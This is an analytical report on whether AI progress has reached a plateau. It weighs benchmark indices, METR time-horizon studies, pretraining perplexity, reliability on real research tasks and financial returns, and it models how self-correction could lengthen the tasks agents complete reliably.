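# Reliable self-correcting reasoning as a way out of an AI plateau: conditions, evidence and effects on investment

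## What do plateau, trough and reliable self-correction mean?

Self-correction is an AI model's ability to detect, locate and repair its own errors while it works. Current language models do this some of the time. A model that did it reliably, on tasks that would take a skilled person days, could run with far less human checking than companies need today. Some forecasters think reliable self-correction is the change most likely to end what they regard as a plateau in AI, a period in which extra computing power and data produce less and less improvement.

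People who follow the field disagree about whether there is an AI plateau, but much of the disagreement is about what the word means. "Plateau" covers at least four different complaints and is easily confused with "trough", a term from a well-known chart of public expectations. The trough refers to public mood and investment, and has little to do with what the systems can do.

### Scaling and what it costs

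Scaling means improving AI by using more compute (roughly, processor time) and more data. Developers can do this at three stages. In pretraining, the long first phase, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference scaling leaves the trained model unchanged and gives it more compute for each task, for example by letting it write pages of reasoning before it answers, or by generating many answers and keeping the best one.

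Using more computation at inference, when a model produces its answer, can bring large gains, but they vary by task. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, a November 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete, reports a TED talk from the previous month by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. Brown said that 20 seconds of thinking per hand had helped a poker bot as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, written in late 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor expected inference scaling to help where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and coding. They expected little benefit in tasks such as translation into a language whose idioms the model never learned, because it cannot work those idioms out by reasoning.

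A scaling law is an observed regularity: as compute grows, the model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve. The best-known statement of it is a 2020 OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. It reported power laws, "with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude", in a passage that Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quotes in order to attack the optimism people built on it. A power law has the form

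error = a × C^(−b)

where C is compute and a and b are constants. Take b = 0.05 as an illustration, and set the starting error at 100. Ten times the compute brings the error down to about 89, a hundred times to 79, a thousand times to 71. The law has held perfectly throughout. But if the starting model cost one unit of compute, the first 11 points of improvement cost 9 extra units, the next 10 points cost 90, and the next 9 points cost 900. Halving the error takes about a million times the original compute.

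So the scaling law still holds and each further gain costs more, as has always been the case. This tends to be hard to see in charts. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first "reasoning model", in September 2024, it published a graph of benchmark scores rising steadily as the model thought for longer. Obsolete pointed out that the horizontal axis was logarithmic and the vertical one was not, so steady gains in score required exponentially more compute. OpenAI had also left the absolute amounts of compute off the axis, so outsiders couldn't tell how much compute each point of improvement took.

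The law describes error in predicting text, but not how that error translates into skills useful to customers. Marcus has argued since 2022 that predicting words in a sentence falls well short of the comprehension a trustworthy system would need.

### Four complaints under one name

The narrowest claim about a plateau is that each larger pretrained model improves less on its predecessor than the last one did. This can be true while reinforcement learning and inference scaling still improve performance.

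Another concerns benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. A test stops being informative once models answer nearly everything on it correctly, because the score has nowhere left to go. The line on the chart goes flat and the models may still be getting better. (The opposite error is possible too. A score can climb on a test that measures little of practical use.)

A third complaint is about unreliable performance on long tasks. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at the same kind of task, while capability is whether it can succeed at all. Narayanan and colleagues call the difference the capability-reliability gap, and illustrate it with a hypothetical food delivery app that works 80% of the time. Researchers often measure performance on long tasks by a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. They define length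 as the time a skilled human would need, regardless of how long the model takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours finishes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, often much shorter, and the 80% figure (or a stricter one) is closer to what an employer would want to know.

Finally there are weak financial returns: companies pay for AI and cannot find the benefit in their accounts.

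Whether AI has reached a plateau depends on the measure used, as a hypothetical example shows. An accounting firm replaces a model that scores 97% on a bookkeeping exam with a successor that scores 98%, which leaves the exam little room to show further improvement. The successor's gains came from reinforcement learning, with almost nothing from pretraining. Its reliability is much better, since it gets a client's monthly books right 80% of the time without supervision, while the old model did so half the time. The firm still saves very little, because nobody knows in advance which fifth of the books are wrong and an accountant has to check all of them.

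Measures of real systems have disagreed in much the same way. In late 2024, o1 was well ahead of OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o in mathematics and coding. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent (software that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited supervision) can reproduce the computational results of research papers. On this benchmark, Narayanan and colleagues found that an agent built on the smaller o1-mini scored only 24%, while one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked o1's kind of training in reasoning, scored 38%. They attributed the gap partly to prompts designed for the older kind of model and partly to training, since as far as they knew nobody had yet trained reasoning models with feedback from an environment, such as the result of running code. Both problems looked fixable to them. The scores are two years old and serve here only as an example of two measures disagreeing.

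### The trough

The research and advisory firm Gartner has published its "hype cycle" since 1995, when its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first one. The chart traces expectations of a technology over time. A trigger starts the interest, and publicity raises expectations to a Peak of Inflated Expectations. Failed projects then lower them into the Trough of Disillusionment. If suppliers improve their products, expectations recover along a Slope of Enlightenment and settle on a Plateau of Productivity. Despite its name, this plateau is a good outcome, with the technology in widespread, paying use.

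The curve is a poor description of how technologies develop. In 2024, *The Economist* traced breakthrough technologies and estimated that perhaps a fifth of them go through the whole sequence of excitement, despondency and wide adoption. Many spread without any slump. Of those that did fall into the trough, it estimated that six in ten never rose again. A speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a talk for clients, also says that some technologies never leave the trough. A technology in the trough therefore may not recover, but its being there is not evidence of a technical limit.

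In August 2025, Gartner (2025) placed AI agents at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. Generative AI, the broader family of systems that produce text, images and code, was already in the trough. BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) cites Gartner figures that show the disappointment. The average company spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, but fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results.

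The 2026 placements are harder to reconcile. In January, Gartner (2026) put AI in the trough "throughout 2026" and, in the same release, forecast that worldwide AI spending would grow by 44% to $2.52 trillion. By September, it was forecasting growth of 49.5% to $2.7 trillion and still placed generative AI in the trough, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*. In the usual sense of a trough, disappointment lowers both expectations and investment, but here only corporate buyers' expectations have fallen. Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock predicted a fairly modest effect, with companies mostly taking AI as a feature of software they already buy and launching fewer ambitious projects of their own.

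Agents stayed at the peak. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* cites a survey in which 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years.

Gartner's 2026 hype cycle for generative AI covered 30 technologies, none of which had reached the Plateau of Productivity, as Hwang reported for Digital Today in May from an account in The Register. But applications such as coding assistants were already on the upward slope, and in *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) Gartner expected assistants and applications to reach the plateau soon. ITmedia reported in September that, in Japan, Gartner put "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models, at the peak. It would be unwise to infer a trend in capability from these positions, because much the same underlying models appear at the peak, in the trough and on the slope within a single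 year, under different labels.

On 1 October, Gartner (2026) wrote that concerns about generative AI had moved "from model capability to application reliability and return on investment". If that is right, buyers worry less about whether a model can do a task than about whether it will do it every time and whether the result is worth the cost.

### One misread column

Suppose a company asks an agent to forecast next year's revenue from a large workbook. One column holds revenue for the year to date, but early on the agent mistakes it for monthly revenue. The company earned $10 million every month, so the column runs 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 120. The agent adds the entries and gets annual revenue of $780 million instead of $120 million. Even if it then makes no mistakes in the growth rate, the hiring plan or the memo to the board, the work is useless because it starts from the wrong total.

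To correct the mistake, the agent must complete several steps, and it can fail at any of them. It must detect that something is wrong, perhaps because another sheet gives the annual total as 120. It must trace the mismatch to the column it misread, rather than conclude that the other sheet is out of date. Then it must reread the column and redo every later step that relied on it. If it fixes the total but not the hiring plan, the correction is only partial.

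A verifier is anything that checks an answer, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a second model or the model itself. If the workbook has a control cell that turns red when totals disagree, the agent has outside help. Self-correction is "intrinsic" when the agent rereads its own work unprompted and realises that such a steady climb looks like a running total. Outside help is limited by the accuracy of the check. Narayanan and colleagues studied a method in which a model keeps producing solutions to a coding task until a verifier accepts one. With a slightly imperfect verifier, performance in many realistic settings peaked at around 10 attempts and then declined, because each extra attempt was another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer.

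Self-correction is reliable when an agent catches and repairs its own errors nearly every time and leaves correct work alone. A model's time horizon depends heavily on this ability because longer tasks offer more chances to make errors, such as misreading a column. Obsolete wrote in November 2024 that it was not yet clear how o1's gains would carry over to longer tasks, and that this would depend a lot on "error rate and error correction".

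### How the plateau claim arose

The psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, and prominent people in the field ridiculed him for it. The claim became respectable in November 2024, when The Information reported that Orion, the model OpenAI was then developing, had improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May to expect a significantly better model. According to Obsolete's account of the report, Orion was better at language but possibly no better at coding, and it could cost more to run. OpenAI employees and other researchers blamed a shortage of good training data, and said that filling the gap with AI-written text made the new model resemble the old ones.

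Reuters and Bloomberg followed with similar accounts of trouble at the leading developers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He did not say that progress was over, saying instead that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." Sutskever had by then left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence, which had much less money than its rivals, and both Obsolete and Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the new message served his interests.

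The evidence supported the pretraining claim but little more. Narayanan and colleagues thought it premature to declare model scaling dead, since outsiders could not tell whether the bigger models had stayed unreleased because they were disappointing or because their training runs had hit fixable technical faults. Marcus went much further in February 2025, arguing that pure scaling had failed and that extra computation at inference would probably not rescue it. He predicted "a major correction, possibly soon", but none had appeared in Gartner's spending figures by September 2026.

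OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its reception revived the argument over whether AI had reached a plateau. After more than two years of anticipation, many users found it a modest step, and some asked for GPT-4o back. This was weaker evidence of a plateau than the headlines suggested. OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4, so people were comparing GPT-5 with one that was only a few months old. Reactions to a launch also reflect what the public had hoped for at least as much as the model itself.

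These episodes did not settle whether AI systems were getting better at finishing long jobs unaided, because hardly anyone was measuring that at the time. The forecasters' scenario can be tested by asking whether more scaling, of any kind, produces a break in reliable autonomous work. A break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a stated measure, such as the 80% time horizon, that the earlier trend did not predict.

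## Has AI progress reached a plateau?

AI progress has not reached a plateau on the broadest measures of AI capability. In late 2026, composite test scores were still rising at least as fast as in 2024. Sceptics question how much these scores matter, and they have good evidence that AI is improving much more slowly at finishing real work reliably than at passing tests. There is also decent evidence that pretraining stalled for a couple of years, at least at OpenAI.

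### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because any one benchmark soon stops being informative, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many of them into one scale, so that people can compare models from different years. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on the field.) The method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness k. Epoch looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once, using a curve of the form

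expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, a model at 150 should score 88%, and one at 160 should score 98%. The score then levels off, with another ten points of capability adding less than two percentage points, but the index will still reflect the improvement if the collection includes a harder benchmark.

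So the complaint about benchmarks is true of individual tests, but we can learn little about the models from it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the same pattern across years of tests, with scores on each one flattening faster than on the last. It also gives a good example of a score that overstated the models' abilities. By 2018 they were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were useless for most tasks.

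In Epoch's tables the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 142.3 for o1 (December 2024), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). These are gains of roughly 9 points a year over the first interval, 12 over the second and 16 over the third. Epoch's analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimates that progress sped up in April 2024, to a rate about 90% higher than before. Its September 2026 update gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. On these figures, the pace of progress increased in 2024 and has been fairly steady since, with no sign of slowing.

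Unlike a minute or a dollar, though, a point on the index has no natural meaning. Nobody knows whether going from 150 to 167 helps users as much as going from 133 to 150 did. The index also relies mostly on tests that a program can mark, which leaves out a great deal of ordinary work.

### METR's time horizons

Time horizons measure AI ability in a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a person. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mainly in software. According to Second Thoughts, the easiest set had 66 tasks that take between one and 30 seconds, while the hardest gave human experts eight hours to make progress on a problem. AI models then tried the same tasks. For each model, METR fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success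 from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. At the time, models succeeded on fewer than 10% of tasks that took people more than about four hours.

The newsletter Understanding AI gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached 12 hours, twice as long as the leading model two months earlier. The horizon therefore grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling every four to five months. METR originally estimated that it had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

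The trouble is that the series has nearly run out of tasks. Those behind the original calculation mostly take people eight hours or less, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and the best models could already do many of them by then. A horizon of 12 hours therefore comes from extending the curve past most of the data. With so few long tasks, a handful of extra successes can move the estimate by hours. The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of late 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes with an upper bound of more than 20 hours, which METR put down to noise. (Its 80% horizon was just 27 minutes.)

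By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and it called measurements above that length unreliable with the current tasks. Some forecasters have instead converted capabilities index scores into hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview by treating the rise in the index from Opus 4.6 as 2.86 doublings. This projection assumes that the earlier relation between the index and the time horizon still holds at lengths nobody has tested.

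METR has been building longer tasks, which is slow and expensive. Timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a working week, and a dependable average requires more than one person. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The horizon series is good evidence against a plateau up to early 2026, but provides little evidence of either a speed-up or a slowdown after that.

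### METR's study of Anthropic

Outsiders normally see only the models that companies release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the company's spending on AI agents. They also interviewed staff about 15 times. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people did the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes long extracts from the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI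 in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR is highly uncertain about this figure and would not be surprised if the true one were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, which has grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

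The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative choices gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower number, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Including unreleased models also changes the estimate. A system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it could add newer internal models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged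 rate. This probably explains most of the difference from Epoch's steadier trend.

The size of the speed-up is therefore quite uncertain, but all of these estimates are above 1. Progress at Anthropic would plateau only if the figure were well below 1.

METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but no faster than before. Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

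The 80% is a judgement that outsiders can do little to check. One piece of evidence is an informal Slack poll. Staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and an individual's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

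Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, nevertheless thinks a number of that size is plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the idea that capability grows through two inputs, training compute and better methods. Suppose that each used to supply half of the growth. If compute keeps its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Better methods in turn need researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these two matter equally, and the experiments get no extra compute, then

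rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

and tripling the rate takes nine times the labour (doubling it takes four). She then raises her guess to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. All of this is very uncertain, as she says herself. The last step is important for the plateau question, because on her assumptions the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. If it stopped growing, progress would slow down again.

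METR looked for such limits and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months in methods, training compute, compute for experiments or data. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, so it was not confident about this either.

The study's biggest weakness is its redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential material "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called the details commercially sensitive and said they could give others a roadmap for going faster. That may be right,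 but the public has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR itself wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

According to Infobae, METR warned of two further problems with the index. It measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison. The first problem matters more for anyone interested in long, messy work, since the study can't show that Anthropic's models are getting better at that twice as fast.

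METR also reviewed Anthropic's public August risk report, which it said "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

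### Pretraining and model size

The best support for a plateau of any kind comes from OpenAI's figures on pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published them as part of a proposal that developers should all report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better predictor has a lower number. (Models really work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

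In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads a perplexity graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were nearly three years apart. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. In his reading, pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a huge leap by GPT-6.2 and a further gap between that and the next internal model. If he is right, Sutskever was right in November 2024 that pretraining had plateaued, and the plateau at OpenAI ended about a year later.

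The flat stretch may be misleading. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes on AI scaling, suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes a concern that the numbers may not be corrected for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. Each longer token is harder to predict, so such a change can make a newer model look worse than it is. OpenAI also admits that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

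Even if the flat stretch is real, the Epoch index began rising faster in the middle of it. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from methods applied after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that making models bigger brings diminishing returns. She points to small recent models that outperform much larger ones from a few years before. This is a good argument against spending ever more on size alone, but a poor one for a general plateau, because the small models improved through changes such as cleaner data and better training methods, which also count as progress. METR's finding about compute at Anthropic suggests the same.

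The 10 November 2026 report from AI100, Stanford University's hundred-year study of artificial intelligence, is more pessimistic about the inputs. It warns that scaling is running short of data and affordable compute. METR disagrees, having seen no significant shortage of either at Anthropic for the coming year, but the two are partly answering different questions. A rich company can have enough for its next few models while the cost of each further gain keeps rising for everyone, as the power law implies. A shortage of inputs is a reason to expect slower progress later, but the recent scores don't yet show a slowdown.

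### Reliability on real work

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. But even with a higher bar, METR's tasks would still be tidier than real work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, has made this second objection most forcefully. In September he interpreted OpenAI's internal data as showing that the 80% time horizon on real research tasks stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026.

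Naam (2026) updated the argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* on 21 November with newer data from OpenAI and Google. He compared the companies' internal 80% horizons with the values expected from the same models' index scores, converted into METR-style hours. The expected values were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. For the best models available on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (an implied 12 minutes or so) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, so they end up with clearly defined ones.

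The 26.7 hours is the weaker side of the comparison because it comes from a conversion rather than a measurement. The same kind of conversion produced 87 hours for Mythos Preview, so part of the gap may be a conversion error. The dozen or so minutes are harder to dismiss because they come from the companies' own records of work.

OpenAI itself presents the data as a story of rapid improvement. Between March and October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of its agents doubled on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours. Both accounts can be right. If one treats each band of tasks as a single point at its (logarithmic) middle and draws a curve of METR's type through the two points, the results are roughly these:

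| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last two rows are a rough calculation from two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so the exact minutes are unreliable. They are, however, close to Naam's. The agents got much better at tasks they used to fail most of the time, but the length of task they complete 80% of the time hardly changed. This progress helps people who have to check every result anyway, but people who want to hand over a job without checking it need agents that succeed reliably on longer tasks.

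Part of the reason may be that failure depends on the type of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Even the short tasks in such a mixture will include some that the agents usually get wrong, which lowers any measure with a strict pass mark.

Naam answers other objections from critics in an addendum. One is that some tasks in the companies' records may have been impossible. An 80% bar is very sensitive to this. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80%. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released comparably detailed figures, so this objection remains open.

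Of the four complaints, this one matters most for the forecasters' scenario, and the evidence partly supports it. Reliability on real tasks is low, and by the 80% measure it improved very little over much of 2026. But the evidence is too limited to establish a lasting plateau, because the record covers only a few months and comes mostly from one company, and the underlying success rates were rising quickly.

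### Financial returns

Stanford's AI100 panel also concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way", which is consistent with the disappointment Gartner has reported among corporate buyers. However, returns can be poor without having plateaued, because an investment can lose money while its results improve every year.

Sales have not flattened. Revenue at the leading developers (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026 when Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compiled the figures. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributes the rising rate to Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year and was becoming a larger part of the total. Revenue measures what customers pay, not whether they recoup that spending or whether the developers cover their costs.

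The benefits also seem to be very uneven. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. These researchers have unusual skills and don't pay for the agents themselves, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how much an ordinary firm would benefit. There is still good evidence that returns are weak across the economy as a whole, but it doesn't show that they have stopped improving.

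## Why do long tasks fail, and how much would self-correction help?

Long tasks fail largely because small risks of error add up, and one early mistake, such as a misread column, can ruin everything after it. Self-correction could make most of those mistakes harmless. In theory, this would let AI complete much longer tasks, but most of the gain comes from catching the last few per cent of errors, and a careless reviewer can cancel it.

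### Errors without repair

Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, that the mistakes are independent, and that any one of them ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then

success = 0.99^n

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, and can't correct its errors, it has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task and a 0.004% chance of completing a 1,000-step task. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 69 steps, and its 80% horizon is 22.

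Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the longest task that the agent completes with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to a test score, but it lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Each doubling of the horizon requires halving the remaining error rate, so steady exponential growth in task length comes from smaller and smaller gains in accuracy. The formula doesn't include the cost of each halving, which may rise.

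### Adding repair

Now let the agent fix its mistakes. At each step, work that is on track goes wrong with chance a, and the agent puts faulty work right with chance c. Over a long task the two flows balance, and the share of the time that the work is on track settles at

on track = c / (a + c)

With a = 1% and c = 20%, the work is on track about 95% of the time, and a task of 10,000 steps is no riskier than one of 100. Even an agent that is poor at repair, with c at only 5%, would be on track 83% of the time.

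This is far too optimistic about real work, because it assumes that every mistake stays repairable until the task ends. An agent may overwrite the only copy of a file or email the wrong figure to a client. It may also misread something and never come across a reason to check. If a share u of errors is beyond repair, the hazard rate (the chance that a task still on track fails irrecoverably in the next step) becomes a × u, and the 50% length is roughly 69/u steps.

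| Share of errors the agent repairs | 50% length (steps) | 80% length (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 22 |
| 50% | 138 | 45 |
| 90% | 690 | 220 |
| 99% | 6,900 | 2,200 |
| 99.9% | 69,000 | 22,000 |

(The table ignores mistakes that still await repair when the task ends, which would shorten these lengths somewhat.)

If each step represents a minute of skilled human work, the 50% length rises from just over an hour with no repair to 11.5 hours when the agent repairs 90% of its errors, and to 115 hours, or nearly three working weeks, at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore lengthens tasks tenfold, while going from no repair to 50% only doubles them. The best argument for the forecasters' scenario is that steady improvement in catching errors could bring little visible benefit for years and then a great deal, although whether the change would look sudden depends on how quickly the share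 of errors repaired rises.

The last rows of the table may be too optimistic. If the agent succeeds at each of the three stages of repair (detecting, tracing and fixing) 95% of the time, it repairs only 86% of its errors, and the 50% length is about 480 steps. To repair 99%, it must succeed at each stage about 99.7% of the time. The remaining errors are also likely to be the hardest ones, such as a misunderstanding that affects both the agent's original work and its review.

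Agents can also complete longer tasks by making fewer mistakes in the first place. The hazard rate is the rate of mistakes multiplied by the share that go uncorrected, so an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes gets the same tenfold gain without getting better at correcting them. A longer time horizon is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a model has learned to correct itself.

### False alarms

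Reviewing work can also damage it. Let A be the share of answers that are right before a review, c the chance that the review fixes a wrong answer, and f the chance that it spoils a right one. Afterwards the share of right answers is

A(1 − f) + (1 − A)c

If A = 90%, c = 30% and f = 5%, ten of every 100 answers start out wrong. The review fixes three of them but spoils 4.5 of the 90 right ones, so accuracy falls to 88.5%. A second pass lowers it to 87.5%, and further passes move it towards c/(c + f), or about 86%. Accuracy approaches that level from any starting point, so a model that started at 60% would gain a lot from the same review.

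A review raises accuracy only if c/f, the rate at which it fixes wrong answers divided by the rate at which it spoils right ones, is greater than A/(1 − A), where A is the accuracy before the review. The ratio must exceed 1.5 at 60% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Better models therefore need much better judgement to gain anything from checking themselves, which is a reason to doubt that self-correction will simply come with general improvement.

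In a long task, a false alarm can turn good work into an error, so the false-alarm rate f adds to the error rate a. Suppose a review after every step halves the share of errors beyond repair, from 10% to 5%, but spoils good work 1% of the time. The error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and the hazard rate is 2% × 5% = 0.1%, the same as without the review.

An outside check can keep f close to zero. The control cell in the revenue workbook, for example, would rarely lead the agent to "fix" a correct figure. When a model has only its own judgement to rely on, f may be much larger. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as one of the field's important negative results that intrinsic self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning.

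### Do real agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the simplest of these models, with a constant risk of failure at every step, roughly fitted METR's data when each step was a minute of human working time. In this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

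Under the model, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons doubled every seven months, as METR's once did, agents would succeed at tasks of a given length 99% of the time about four years after they could succeed half the time. At the more recent pace of four to five months per doubling, the wait would be two to two and a half years.

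For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord considered this close enough to the half-life model's prediction, given the noise. But across the models in METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, a consistently larger gap than the half-life model predicts.

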